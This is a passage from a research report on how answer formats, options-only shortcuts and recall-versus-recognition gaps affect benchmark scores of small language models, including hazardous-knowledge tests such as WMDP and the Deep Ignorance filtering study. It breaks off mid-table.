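| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 65.4% | 41.9% | 44.9% | 77.2% |

The smallest model scored at chance on HellaSwag when answering by letter, but on MMLU it scored 11 points higher by letter than by cloze. So it can match answers to letters, but not on every kind of task. Part of the problem is that a prompt without examples doesn't make clear that the model should follow a half-finished description with a letter. A single worked example raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's HellaSwag score from 44.9% to 73.5%, but raised the one-billion-parameter model's score only from 25.2% to 31.4%.

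Worked examples can also lower a model's score. With no examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama-3.2-1B scored 67.4% when answering by letter on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions. With five examples, its letter score fell to 46.0%, while its cloze score rose from 55.0% to 68.8%. A tester who used only the five-example letter format would have underestimated this model by more than 20 points. The instruction-tuned version's score fell only slightly, from 75.3% to 74.1%.

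Lee and colleagues argue that even choosing the better format for each benchmark understates what models can do, because individual questions suit different formats. They trained a classifier to choose a format for each question, and scores on HellaSwag and similar tasks rose by several points on average. But the classifier's input included which option was correct, so it could learn to pick whichever format gave the right answer. The gains are therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge. On MMLU, the benchmark closest to WMDP in form, the classifier lowered the scores of 19 of the 22 models.

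In the worst case, the answer format hides all of a model's knowledge. On a four-option test, a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest should score 62.5%, but if it can't match answers to their letters, it scores about 25%, the same as guessing. Small base models from 2023 and early 2024 came close to this worst case, and so do models early in training.

Instruction-tuned small models from 2024 onwards probably lose much less on WMDP, because most of its questions resemble MMLU's, and these models score higher on MMLU with letter scoring. The evidence is thinner for small models released in 2025 and 2026, because the Qwen3 models are the only ones in the comparison with up to eight billion parameters that are newer than 2024. The Llama and Mistral models of that size date from 2024.

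A model can still lose part of its score because of the format. When Moore and colleagues reworded their prompts so that the model judged each letter in turn as the "best" choice, Llama 3's score on MMLU fell from 57.4% to 34.1%, although the questions and options were the same. Long options may also be harder to bind to their letters. Robinson and colleagues suggest this as one reason Codex did worse when it answered by letter on a benchmark of practical tasks. The same problem could affect WMDP's cybersecurity questions, some of which involve code.

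A good score in one subject rules out a complete failure of the format. Zephyr-7B could not have reached 65.5% on WMDP's biology questions without linking letters to answers, so its 42.9% in cybersecurity is unlikely to be mainly a format problem. If a model scores near 25% in all three subjects, the format may have failed completely. The colour-copying test is a quick way to check, provided the tester uses the same prompt layout as in the hazard test.

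## How listed options let a model score without knowing the answer

Once a small model can match answers to letters, the opposite problem arises, because the options themselves can help it find the right answer.

### Ways to choose without recalling

Take an invented question: why do bakers cut the surface of a loaf before baking it?

- A: To kill all of the yeast
- B: To let the bread expand along the cuts instead of tearing at a weak point in its surface
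- C: To make the loaf heavier
- D: To add salt

The answer is B, and someone who has never baked could find it in several ways. Cutting a loaf can't make it heavier or add salt, which leaves two options. B is by far the longest, and correct answers are often longest because question writers add detail to make them strictly true. It also repeats the words "cut" and "surface". Even someone who saw only the options could guess that the question was about cutting bread, since B mentions cuts and gives a reason for them.

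Length and repeated words are shortcuts that a simple program could use in any subject. Elimination requires some understanding of what a cut can do, and working out the missing question requires more. But a model could use any of these methods and still wrongly write that the cuts let heat reach the middle of the loaf when asked without options.

### Tests that leave out the question

Removing the question is one way to measure how much the options alone help a model. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four models this way on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag, giving them only the options and a few worked examples that also left out the question. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and dataset, the model beat a program that always picks the most common answer letter. Llama 2 70B scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, about 33 points above that program. People wrote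 HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed the answers.

Memorised answer keys don't seem to explain the results. When Balepur and colleagues kept the question but left the options blank, or made all four identical, the models rarely did better than the program. Judging each option separately didn't fully explain their success on ARC and MMLU, so the models were probably comparing options with each other. For example, if three options are odd numbers and one is even, the even number stands out.

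The models could sometimes work out the question from the options too. Balepur and colleagues had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. They examined 50 ARC cases in which this led Llama 2 70B to the correct option, and in 18 of them its question meant the same as the original. Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, did this in 5 of 50 such cases.

Training can make a small model much better at picking correct answers from the options alone. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to pick correct options without showing it the questions. On new sets of options, it scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where chance is 10%. Before this training, it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. An options-only score shows how much of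 a test a model could pass without the questions, but Chandak and colleagues point out that a model won't necessarily find answers this way when it also sees the question.

### What 46% for the longest option implies

WMDP's biology questions have the same weakness. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of them right.

The researchers tested whether leaving texts about dangerous biology out of a model's training data keeps it ignorant of the subject. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They trained only until the unfiltered model reached about 50% on WMDP biology, and used the rest of their computing budget for the filtering experiments. The unfiltered model's final score was 52.8%.

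That is only seven points better than a rule that involves no biology, but it doesn't follow that the model knows only 7% of the answers, or that it used the rule at all. Suppose it knows a share $k$ of the answers and picks the longest option on the rest. If the answers it knows are no more likely than others to be the longest, its accuracy is

$$p = k + 0.46(1-k).$$

If a model chooses by the length of the options when it doesn't know the answer, a score of 52.8% means that it knows about 13% of the answers. If it guesses blindly, the usual correction gives 37%. The total score is consistent with either figure, or anything in between. Zephyr-7B's corrected score of 54% in biology would fall to about 36% if it chose by length when it didn't know the answer.

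Even 13% is not a firm minimum, because there are better ways to guess than by length. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7% when given only the options, more than the unfiltered model scored when given the questions as well.

A tester can check whether a model relies on option length by scoring it separately on questions where the longest option is correct and questions where it isn't. A model that knows 13% of the answers and otherwise picks the longest option would score 100% on the first group and 13% on the second. A model that ignores length should score about the same on both.

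### Two stricter sets of questions

To check for more than length cues, O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. All three chose correctly on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions. If their successes had been unrelated, all three would have been right on only about 180, so the models were probably responding to the same features. Removing those 405 left a stricter multiple-choice set of 868 questions.

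Some shortcuts remain, because a question stayed in the set if at least one of the three models missed it. The published totals imply that Llama 3.3 70B still got about 34% of the 868 right without seeing the questions. The other two models got 29% and 27%.

The other set is for cloze scoring, where a model has no list of options to compare or eliminate. OpenAI's o3 model identified 197 questions that don't work in that format, and the remaining 1,076 form the cloze set.

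### How the filtered models scored

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data with a list of 6,178 specialist terms. The strong filter removed documents that contained at least two of them. The weak filter did the same for most of training, but in the last phase a classifier let some of the flagged documents back in.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 removed | The 868 kept | Cloze set |
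|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | About chance |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | About chance |

The filtered models still scored about 40% on the full test, which a reader could mistake for a fair amount of hazardous knowledge, but they showed none on the cloze test. The result on the stricter multiple-choice set was less clear, because both models scored about nine points above chance, with a margin of error of about three.

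After correction for guessing, the filtered models scored 12% and 13% on the 868 questions. If they knew that many answers, some of that knowledge should have shown up in cloze scoring. The unfiltered model's corrected score was 24% on the 868 questions and 15% on the cloze set, about three-fifths as high. At the same ratio, the filtered models would have scored about 31% on cloze before correction, clearly above chance. Their actual cloze scores were lower, which suggests that part of their multiple-choice score came from skill at using the options.

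Two further experiments also suggest that models can score without knowing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues searched for a change to a model's activations that would make it answer 32 sample questions correctly, then applied the change to other questions. This worked surprisingly well on the filtered models in multiple choice but not in cloze. They speculate that the models had learned general tricks for multiple choice. They also trained filtered models on biology texts deliberately filled with errors, and the models' scores often went up. Errors can't teach correct facts, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the texts made the models better at exploiting cues in the tests.

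There are other possible explanations. The filters may have missed some relevant texts, and ordinary biology, which stayed in the training data, can help a model rule out options. The two sets also don't contain the same questions, and cloze scoring penalises correct answers with unusual wording, so it may miss weak knowledge altogether, in which case the three-fifths ratio wouldn't hold.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one because their training data contained fewer multiple-choice questions, and largely ruled this out. They trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the term list flagged. Both models gained about two points on the stricter set, so the gap of about ten points between them remained.

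Filtering biology texts out of the training data lowered the models' scores by 17 to 24 points on the 405 questions left out of the stricter set, but by only about nine points on the questions that remained. If general test-taking skill were enough to answer the 405, filtering should have made little difference to those scores. Some of the 405 must therefore have tested knowledge of biology that the stricter set no longer tests.

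*BenchMarker* (2026) presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests. Models score much higher on questions they can answer from the options alone than on other questions. But when the toolkit also considers how the models reached the answer, and flags only questions they answered through shortcuts, they score slightly lower on the flagged questions. So a question that a model can answer from the options alone isn't necessarily badly written, and may just be easy for a model that knows the field.

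These results don't show what the models would write, even on the cloze set. The 2026 conference version of *Deep Ignorance* lists its reliance on multiple-choice questions as a limitation.

### Whether small models use shortcuts less than large ones

Small models seem to infer less from the options alone. Balepur and colleagues tested Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and found that options-only accuracy rose with size. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested whether twelve models could reconstruct hidden medical questions from their options. The strongest models succeeded about 25% of the time, and the models that did this best also tended to have the highest multiple-choice scores.

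However, small models may depend more on having the options. When *From Small to Large* removed them, the average gap between larger and smaller models from the same provider grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points, widening in all six pairs. The two findings are compatible. A model that sees the options without the question has to infer what they are about, which favours a large model. When the question is included, the options can also help a model use knowledge too weak to produce an answer unaided, and small models probably have more knowledge of that kind.

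*AbductionBench* (2026) tests whether models can choose the best explanation for a set of facts. When models could select more than one explanation, average accuracy fell by 4 points for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, 7 for one with 4 billion and 28 for one with 2 billion. This suggests that the smallest model could often tell which explanation was best but was much worse at judging whether each one was good enough.

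O'Brien and colleagues also ran their stricter sets on other small models:

| Model | All questions | The 405 removed | The 868 kept | Cloze set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 69.6% | 87.2% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

Removing the guessable questions lowered every model's score by eight or nine points, so these shortcuts can't explain most of the models' margin above chance. Gemma 3 4B beat the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model by nine points on the 868 questions but only matched it on cloze. Gemma may be better at using the options, or it may have knowledge that cloze scoring doesn't pick up.

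### Comparing written answers with a reference

Chandak and colleagues avoid both problems with answer matching, in which the model sees only the question and writes its own answer. A second model then checks whether that answer means the same thing as the correct one. The second model doesn't need subject knowledge, because it only has to recognise a paraphrase.

To compare this with other methods, they used difficult maths problems, for which a program can check written answers reliably. They measured how often each method agreed with the program about whether Qwen2.5-7B had solved a problem. Some agreement occurs by chance, so they used Scott's $\pi$, which subtracts it:

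$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = m^2 + (1-m)^2.$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, and $m$ is the share of answers marked correct, averaged over the two methods. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

| Method | Scott's $\pi$ |
|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
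| DeepSeek-V3 grading the written answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matching the written answer to a reference | 0.97 |

If each method marked half the answers correct, a $\pi$ of 0.26 would mean that the two methods agreed on 63% of the problems, compared with 50% by chance. About 85% of the errors in multiple choice were false positives, where the model picked the correct option but wrote a wrong answer when given no options.

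Cloze scoring did even worse, which matters for *Deep Ignorance* because its clearest result depends on it. But maths may be an unusually hard case, because models usually solve maths problems by writing out their reasoning, which cloze scoring doesn't allow. Recalling a fact about a virus may not require written reasoning.

Answer matching also worked on questions with answers in ordinary language. Two people graded answers to 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Small Qwen3 models agreed with the human graders almost as well as the humans agreed with each other. On the GPQA-Diamond questions, models scored more than 20% lower when they had to write the answer than when they could choose it.

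The main obstacle to using the method on WMDP is how the questions are worded. Many multiple-choice questions have several correct answers, or are unclear about what kind of answer is wanted unless the options are shown. For example, bakers cut loaves partly for decoration, but a model that gave this reason would be marked wrong because the reference answer gives a different one. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their questions for reasons like these. They didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving vague answers or listing several at once.

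### Partial knowledge can still be useful

A model that picks the right option without a shortcut, but can't write the answer, may still have useful knowledge. It might rule out three approaches that would have taken a user weeks, or confirm the correct one. Users sometimes have candidate answers, such as from a web search or from asking the model the same question several times. A free-recall test would give the model no credit for being able to help them choose.

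This is a good reason not to dismiss a score like the unfiltered model's 43% on the 868 questions. But a multiple-choice test always includes a correct option, and a user's own list may not. The user needs a model that can reject every candidate when all are wrong, and the *AbductionBench* results suggest that very small models are bad at judging candidates one by one.

Testers can measure this ability by showing each option separately and asking whether it is correct, as Chandak and colleagues did. The model passes a question only if it accepts the right answer and rejects all the others. With four options, a model that answers at random passes one question in 16. Qwen2.5-7B passed about 50% of the maths problems this way and wrote correct answers to about 52%, but these were often different problems.

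## The same facts asked both ways, by model size

Removing the answer options lowers almost every model's score. If small models' scores drop more than large models' scores, multiple-choice tests especially overstate what small models know, and developers should discount small models' scores more heavily. Checking this requires asking models of several sizes the same questions in both formats and deciding how to measure the gap between their scores.

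### Three measures of the gap

Suppose a large model scores 80% on a four-option test and 60% in free recall, while a small one scores 40% and 5%.

| Measure | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 80 − 60 = 20 points | 40 − 5 = 35 points |
| Guess-corrected gap | 73 − 60 = 13 points | 20 − 5 = 15 points |
| Share of corrected recognition that survives as recall | 60 / 73 = 82% | 5 / 20 = 25% |

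By the first measure, the small model's gap is almost twice as wide. But guessing supplies 20 points of its multiple-choice score and only 7 of the large model's, and once the correction removes those points the gaps are nearly equal. The third measure separates the models again. If $p$ is the multiple-choice score, $r$ the free-recall score and $C$ the number of options, the surviving share is

$$s = \frac{r}{(p - 1/C)\,/\,(1 - 1/C)}.$$

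The corrected gap estimates how many facts in every hundred a model can pick out but not state. The surviving share is the fraction of recognised facts that the model can also recall. It is more useful to a developer who has only a multiple-choice score and wants to know how far to discount it. The two measures can suggest opposite conclusions. A model that recognises 10% of the facts and recalls none has a gap of only 10 points but a surviving share of zero. The share becomes unreliable when multiple-choice accuracy is near chance, because the corrected recognition score it divides by is then close to zero.

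On the medical questions in *From Small to Large*, the larger models' average lead grew from 10.1 points with answer options to 13.4 without them. Guessing alone could explain why the options seemed to help the smaller models more. On a four-option test, guessing shrinks every difference in knowledge to three-quarters of its size. Dividing 10.1 by 0.75 gives 13.5, almost exactly the lead in free recall.

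The published averages imply that smaller and larger models alike had a corrected gap of about 25 points, and that 63% of the smaller models' corrected recognition survived, against 69% for the larger ones. Guessing alone could therefore explain why the lead widened. (Two of the six "smaller" models also have more than ten billion parameters.)

Comparing one model before and after a change requires a different adjustment. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), a study of models with some of their weights removed, divides the drop in accuracy in each format by the most it could have fallen.

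### Public-health questions with and without options

*Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025), from the UK Health Security Agency, gives a fuller comparison across sizes. It introduces PubHealthBench, a set of about 8,000 questions on 687 government guidance documents. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the questions, each with one correct answer and six wrong ones, so random guessing would score about 14%. For the comparison of formats, 24 models answered the same 760 questions with the options and then without them.

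Every model did worse without answer options. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, lost the least, falling from 92% to 74%. Phi-4-4B lost 63 points, Llama 3.1 8B lost 62, and Phi-4-14B lost more than 45. But Gemma 3 12B lost about 28, much like leading proprietary models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5.

Five families of open models include more than one size. The last two columns below correct for guessing among seven options.

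| Model | Multiple choice | Written answer | Corrected gap | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 46% | 18% | 19 points | 49% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73% | 37% | 32 points | 54% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80% | 52% | 25 points | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83% | 55% | 25 points | 69% |
| Phi-4 4B | 82% | 19% | 60 points | 24% |
| Phi-4 14B | 87% | 39% | 46 points | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 19% | 59 points | 24% |
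| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 41% | 44 points | 48% |
| Command-R 7B | 73% | 23% | 45 points | 34% |
| Command-R 32B | 81% | 34% | 44 points | 44% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 75% | 34% | 37 points | 48% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 78% | 39% | 36 points | 52% |

The surviving share rises with size in all five families, which supports the claim that small models lose proportionally more. The corrected gap gives weaker support. It is clearly wider for the smaller model in the Phi-4 and Llama families, but differs by only about a point in the Command-R and OLMo 2 families. Among the Gemma 3 models, it is widest at four billion parameters and narrowest at one billion, because the smallest model recognised too little for the gap to be large.

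Size matters less than which family a model belongs to. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B both scored about 80% on multiple choice, but Gemma wrote acceptable answers to 52% of the questions without options and Llama to only 19%. Models of the same size can also differ. Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B both scored 82.9% on multiple choice, but Gemma 2 scored 33% on written answers and Gemma 3 scored 55%. Using a single correction to estimate written scores from multiple-choice scores would therefore be badly wrong for some small models.

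### How the grading affects the comparison

Some of these differences may come from how the models write. The grader, GPT-4o mini, received the correct option, the passage the question was based on and five related passages. It had to reject any response that left out a key detail or added one the passages didn't support. A model that stated the right fact and then added unsupported advice would therefore fail, though it would have passed the multiple-choice version.

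Harris and colleagues found that the main problems were omissions and contradictions rather than additions. For example, one question was how long a care home should keep up heightened surveillance after everyone has finished treatment for scabies. The answer in the guidance is 12 weeks, but o1 gave four, which is a plain error of recall. A response that omits one of several required steps, however, may still contain most of what a user needs.

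The grader was more than 99% accurate on about 10,500 check answers. Harris and colleagues made these by putting known right and wrong options into chat-style templates, so they were probably easier to judge than real responses. When three other models also graded the real responses, agreement among the four graders was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is high enough to trust a difference of 30 points, but perhaps not a difference of five.

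Refusals distort the comparison in the other direction. GPT-4o seemed to lose only 19 points, one of the smallest falls, but its multiple-choice score of 81% counted refusals as errors. It scored 92% on the questions it answered, and its fall from that score would be about 31 points.

A small model can even do better in free text than on multiple choice. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) tested models on judging how urgently patients need care. On some cases where the right answer was C, a four-billion-parameter model reached it in free text but consistently picked B when given the options. Shuffling the options raised its accuracy to the free-text level. The model had no simple preference for the letter B, so the original layout apparently interacted with a preference for certain answers. Results for the larger models hardly changed.

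Chemicals and toxicology is the part of PubHealthBench closest to hazardous knowledge, but the published results for it cover only multiple choice. Most models did slightly worse on it than overall. Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.2% against 80.0% overall, and Gemma 3 4B scored 69.7% against 72.2%. Gemma 3 1B did slightly better, at 49.4% against 47.6%. These results don't show how much the models' scores would drop on chemical questions without options, and the guidance is about protecting people from chemicals, not misusing them.

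### Facts a model stores but doesn't state

PubHealthBench results don't show whether a small model that fails to write an answer never learned it or learned it but can't recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a test designed to separate these two cases. It has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which most developers probably include in their training data.

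One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of another group formed the Scottish band Love and Money. The ten questions about it are of three kinds:

| What they test | Questions | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2 | The Wikipedia passage up to the point where Paterson's name appears, to be completed, or the same passage ending in a question |
| Free recall | 4 | A question alone, asking for the bassist or for the band, in two wordings each |
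| Recognition | 4 | The same four questions with four options |

Thirteen models answered every question eight times, both with and without reasoning first, which produced about 4.5 million responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them. If $c$ of the eight responses are correct and $i$ are incorrect, the grade for the question is

$$g = \frac{c}{c+i}.$$

Partly correct and unclear responses count as neither correct nor incorrect. A fact counts as encoded if $g$ exceeds 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions, which the model answers without reasoning. It counts as known only if $g$ exceeds 0.5 on all four free-recall questions.

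The second standard is deliberately much stricter. Completing a passage once shows that the fact is somewhere in the model, but usable knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. Under this standard, a model that always names the bassist when given the band but never the band when given the bassist doesn't count as knowing the fact. This makes recall look worse than it might be to a user, who usually needs the answer in only one direction.

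Calderon and colleagues tested four sizes of Gemma 3. Two frontier models appear here for comparison, and all recall figures are without reasoning.

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded but not recalled | Recalled | Share of encoded facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.5% | 0.9% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 32.5% | 10.4% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 23.6% | 37% |
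| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 40.2% | 36.2% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 33.7% | 61.6% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 25.8% | 72.2% | 74% |

(The few facts missing from each row are ones that the model wasn't found to have encoded but got right after reasoning.)

From the smallest Gemma model to the largest, the share of facts not encoded falls from 85% to 23%. The share that a model has encoded but doesn't give when asked directly nearly triples, from 13.5% to 40.2%. Calderon and colleagues count these as recall failures only if the model still can't recall them after reasoning. By that count, recall failures rise from 13.0% at one billion parameters to 32.8% at 12 billion, then dip to 31.6% at 27 billion.

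A larger model can have more recall failures and still be better at recall. If $E$ is the share of facts that a model encodes and $q$ is the share of those it recalls, its recall failures are

$$F = E(1-q).$$

Both $E$ and $q$ grow with model size. Gemma 3 1B recalls almost none of what it encodes, but it encodes so little that $F$ is only about 0.14 × 0.94 = 0.13. For Gemma 3 12B, $F$ is 0.64 × 0.63 = 0.40. Once a model encodes nearly everything, $E$ can hardly grow, so further increases in $q$ lower $F$, to 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

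The figures for the smallest model are the least certain. About 10% of its facts are excluded because no response to the relevant questions could be graded. Counting partly correct responses as correct raises the share of facts it encodes from 14% to 22%, though most are still not encoded.

### Which models have the widest gap

WikiProfile's recall failures differ somewhat from the gap between recognition and recall. A model can pick the right option for a fact it hasn't encoded by ruling out the others, and it can encode a fact but fail to match it to the right option's letter. Both tests included the Gemma 3 models, though, so the two patterns can be compared.

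| Model | Corrected gap, PubHealthBench | Encoded but not recalled, WikiProfile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 19 points | 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32 points | 32.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25 points | 40.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 points | 40.2% |

The PubHealthBench gap and WikiProfile's recall failures are both lowest for the smallest model and rise steeply between one and four billion parameters. Above four billion, the gap narrows, while the recall failures keep growing up to 12 billion. One possible reason is that official health advice appears in many places, whereas many of the Wikipedia facts are obscure. WikiProfile also requires recall in both directions.

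Smaller models fail to recall a larger proportion of the facts they recognise or encode, and this holds in every model family that either test covered at several sizes. The gap in the number of facts does not keep widening as models shrink, because very small models recognise few facts. Mid-sized and large models probably hold the most facts that they don't state.

When a phone-sized model with one billion parameters scores poorly on free recall in subjects like these, the main reason is that it hasn't encoded the facts. For a model with four billion parameters, which also fits on a phone, a poor score is much weaker evidence that the facts are missing, since Gemma 3 4B had encoded about four times as many of the Wikipedia facts as it could recall without reasoning.

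### Rare facts

The details that would matter most to an attacker are often specialised, so a test of well-known facts may not predict how a model handles them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited and most-visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but the gap in recall was wider. It recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones.

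In ten of the 13 models, popularity affected recall much more than encoding. The exceptions were Gemma 3 at one, four and 12 billion parameters. In Gemma 3 4B, rare facts were far less likely to be encoded than popular ones. Large models have often stored the rare facts they can't state, but small models are more likely never to have learned them.

Page views are a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training data, because a technical detail may be on a Wikipedia page that few people visit and also in hundreds of scientific papers. PubHealthBench allows a different comparison, between guidance for the general public and guidance for clinicians. When given answer options, Llama 3.1 8B scored 83% on the public guidance and 77% on the clinical guidance. When it had to write its own answers, it scored 38% and 16%. The drop from public to clinical guidance is much steeper for written answers,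 though those scores come from a smaller sample.

*From Small to Large* found something similar with familiar questions. It counted a question as familiar to a model if the model could reconstruct it from the options alone. Models scored 7.4 points higher on familiar questions than on unfamiliar ones when they had the options, and 14.5 points higher when they didn't. Correcting for guessing raises the first figure to about 10, so familiarity still matters more in recall. (Familiar questions may simply be easier, which would help in both formats.)

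This bears on how well WMDP works as a proxy. Li and colleagues found that two models did about as well on sensitive biology questions as on the public ones, but they compared them only in multiple choice. If the sensitive facts are also rarer, a model could recognise both kinds equally well but recall fewer of the sensitive ones. Free-recall scores on the public questions would then overstate how much the model could recall of the sensitive material.

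### Questions that reverse the order of the text

Models learn facts from sentences that run in a particular order. A model that has often read "Bauxite is the main ore of aluminium" has practised producing "aluminium" after "bauxite", but not "bauxite" after "aluminium". "What is the main ore of aluminium?" is a reversed question because it asks for the word that came first. The tendency to fail such questions is called the reversal curse.

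In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models recalled encoded facts less often when the question was reversed. GPT-5 went from 82.9% on direct questions to 74% on reversed ones. When the models were given options to choose from, nine did better on the reversed questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the link between the two things in a fact and have trouble only producing the answer.

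A multiple-choice test can therefore overstate recall of the same fact by different amounts, depending on the direction in which the question is asked. The effect is less distinctive in small models, which most often fail both versions of the question. In larger models, failing only the reversed version becomes the most common error.

The wording of a question mattered much less than its direction. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's phrasing with more conversational versions in 104 statistical tests, and found no significant difference in any of them.

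### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In large models, this helps even with facts that need no working out, such as where a band played its first concert. Among models trained to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. The difference suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model recall facts it has already stored, perhaps because the reasoning text resembles the context in which it learned them.

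The Gemma 3 models gained less. They had no special training in reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues prompted them to think step by step. The table above and the published results imply these recovery rates:

| Model | Share of recall failures recovered by reasoning |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 11% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 64% |

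Reasoning also made the 4B, 12B and 27B models less consistent. They became more likely to give the right answer at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to give it nearly every time. A model that had repeated the same wrong answer eight times might now give the right one twice and various wrong answers the other six times. A user who couldn't tell which answer was right would gain little from that. The models trained to reason improved on both measures.

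These results can't separate the effects of size and training, since no small model in the study had been trained to reason. GPT-4.1, a larger model that also relied on prompting, became slightly more consistent, so size may play some part. Newer small models with reasoning training may not behave like Gemma 3.

A comparison between formats can also mislead if a model reasons more in one than in the other. In *From Small to Large*, Qwen 3.5 9B used an average of about 5,700 tokens per question with options and about 530 without them, including the prompts. The two averages cover slightly different sets of questions, but that can hardly explain a tenfold difference. The model may have scored lower without options partly because it reasoned less.

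### Hazardous questions in both formats

No known test covers hazardous questions both with and without answer options across a range of model sizes. The usual tools measure only recognition. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of programs for testing open models, uses letter scoring on WMDP, as Reflection AI did for Beam's chemistry result.

The closest thing to a paired set is the cloze set that O'Brien and colleagues made from 1,076 of WMDP's biology questions, though cloze scoring still compares four prepared answers. A tester could give the same questions to a family of models such as Gemma 3, have the models write their own answers, and grade the answers by answer matching.

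Until someone does this, the claim that small models recall a smaller share of the hazardous knowledge they recognise is an inference from results on health advice, medical exams and Wikipedia. The inference seems reasonable, because models store dangerous facts the same way as any others. But some developers filter dangerous facts out of the training data, which would leave fewer to recognise or recall. Most also train their models to refuse questions about them, which would make the gap look wider than it is unless the tester counted refusals separately.

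Extra training in a subject may change the gap too. In *From Small to Large*, MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, which Google had specialised for medicine, lost the most when the answer options were removed. They lost 40.0 and 37.6 points, against an average of 31.3 for all twelve models. If specialised training generally improves recognition more than recall, further training on hazardous texts could raise a small model's WMDP score more than it improves what the model can tell a user. The evidence is mixed, though, because MedGemma 4B lost 28.4 points on the newest of the three medical question sets, which is close to average.

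## Whether an answer a model fails to give is missing or hard to reach

A wrong answer in free recall shows only that the model assigned some other answer a higher probability. The correct answer may have been almost as probable or extremely improbable, and the written text doesn't show which.

### How a likely answer can fail to appear

If the correct answer starts with the third or fourth most probable token, greedy decoding never produces it, and asking the same question again gives the same wrong text. The first token matters most because the rest of the answer must follow from it.

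In the invented ore example, where "alumina" had a probability of 20% and "bauxite" 4%, "bauxite" might rank fourth in the whole vocabulary, but a greedy test would just record a wrong answer. Users can also sample, which means letting the model pick each token at random in proportion to its probability. If one sample is correct with probability $\theta$, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ samples is

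$$1-(1-\theta)^k.$$

The chance that at least one sample gives the answer "bauxite" is 34% with ten samples and 87% with 50. Testers call the average of this chance over a set of questions pass@$k$, where $k$ is the number of samples. A single greedy attempt can therefore badly understate what a model can write. Sampling can also miss answers, because many settings exclude the least probable tokens.

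### Answers that slip in rank when weights are removed

Pruning deletes some of a model's weights to make it smaller and cheaper to run. *The Benchmark Illusion* examines whether a pruned model that gets a question wrong has lost the answer or just ranks it lower. In the main experiments, the researchers removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B without retraining it. They tested it on 200 questions in each of several languages, because the same pruning harms performance in some languages far more than in others. Accuracy on written answers fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

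The researchers kept only the questions that the original model answered correctly both in writing and in multiple choice. For the multiple-choice version, they compared the probabilities of the four answer texts, so the model didn't have to match answers to letters. They then counted how many correct answers the pruned model could still select but no longer wrote.

| Language | Selectable but not written after pruning |
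|---|---|
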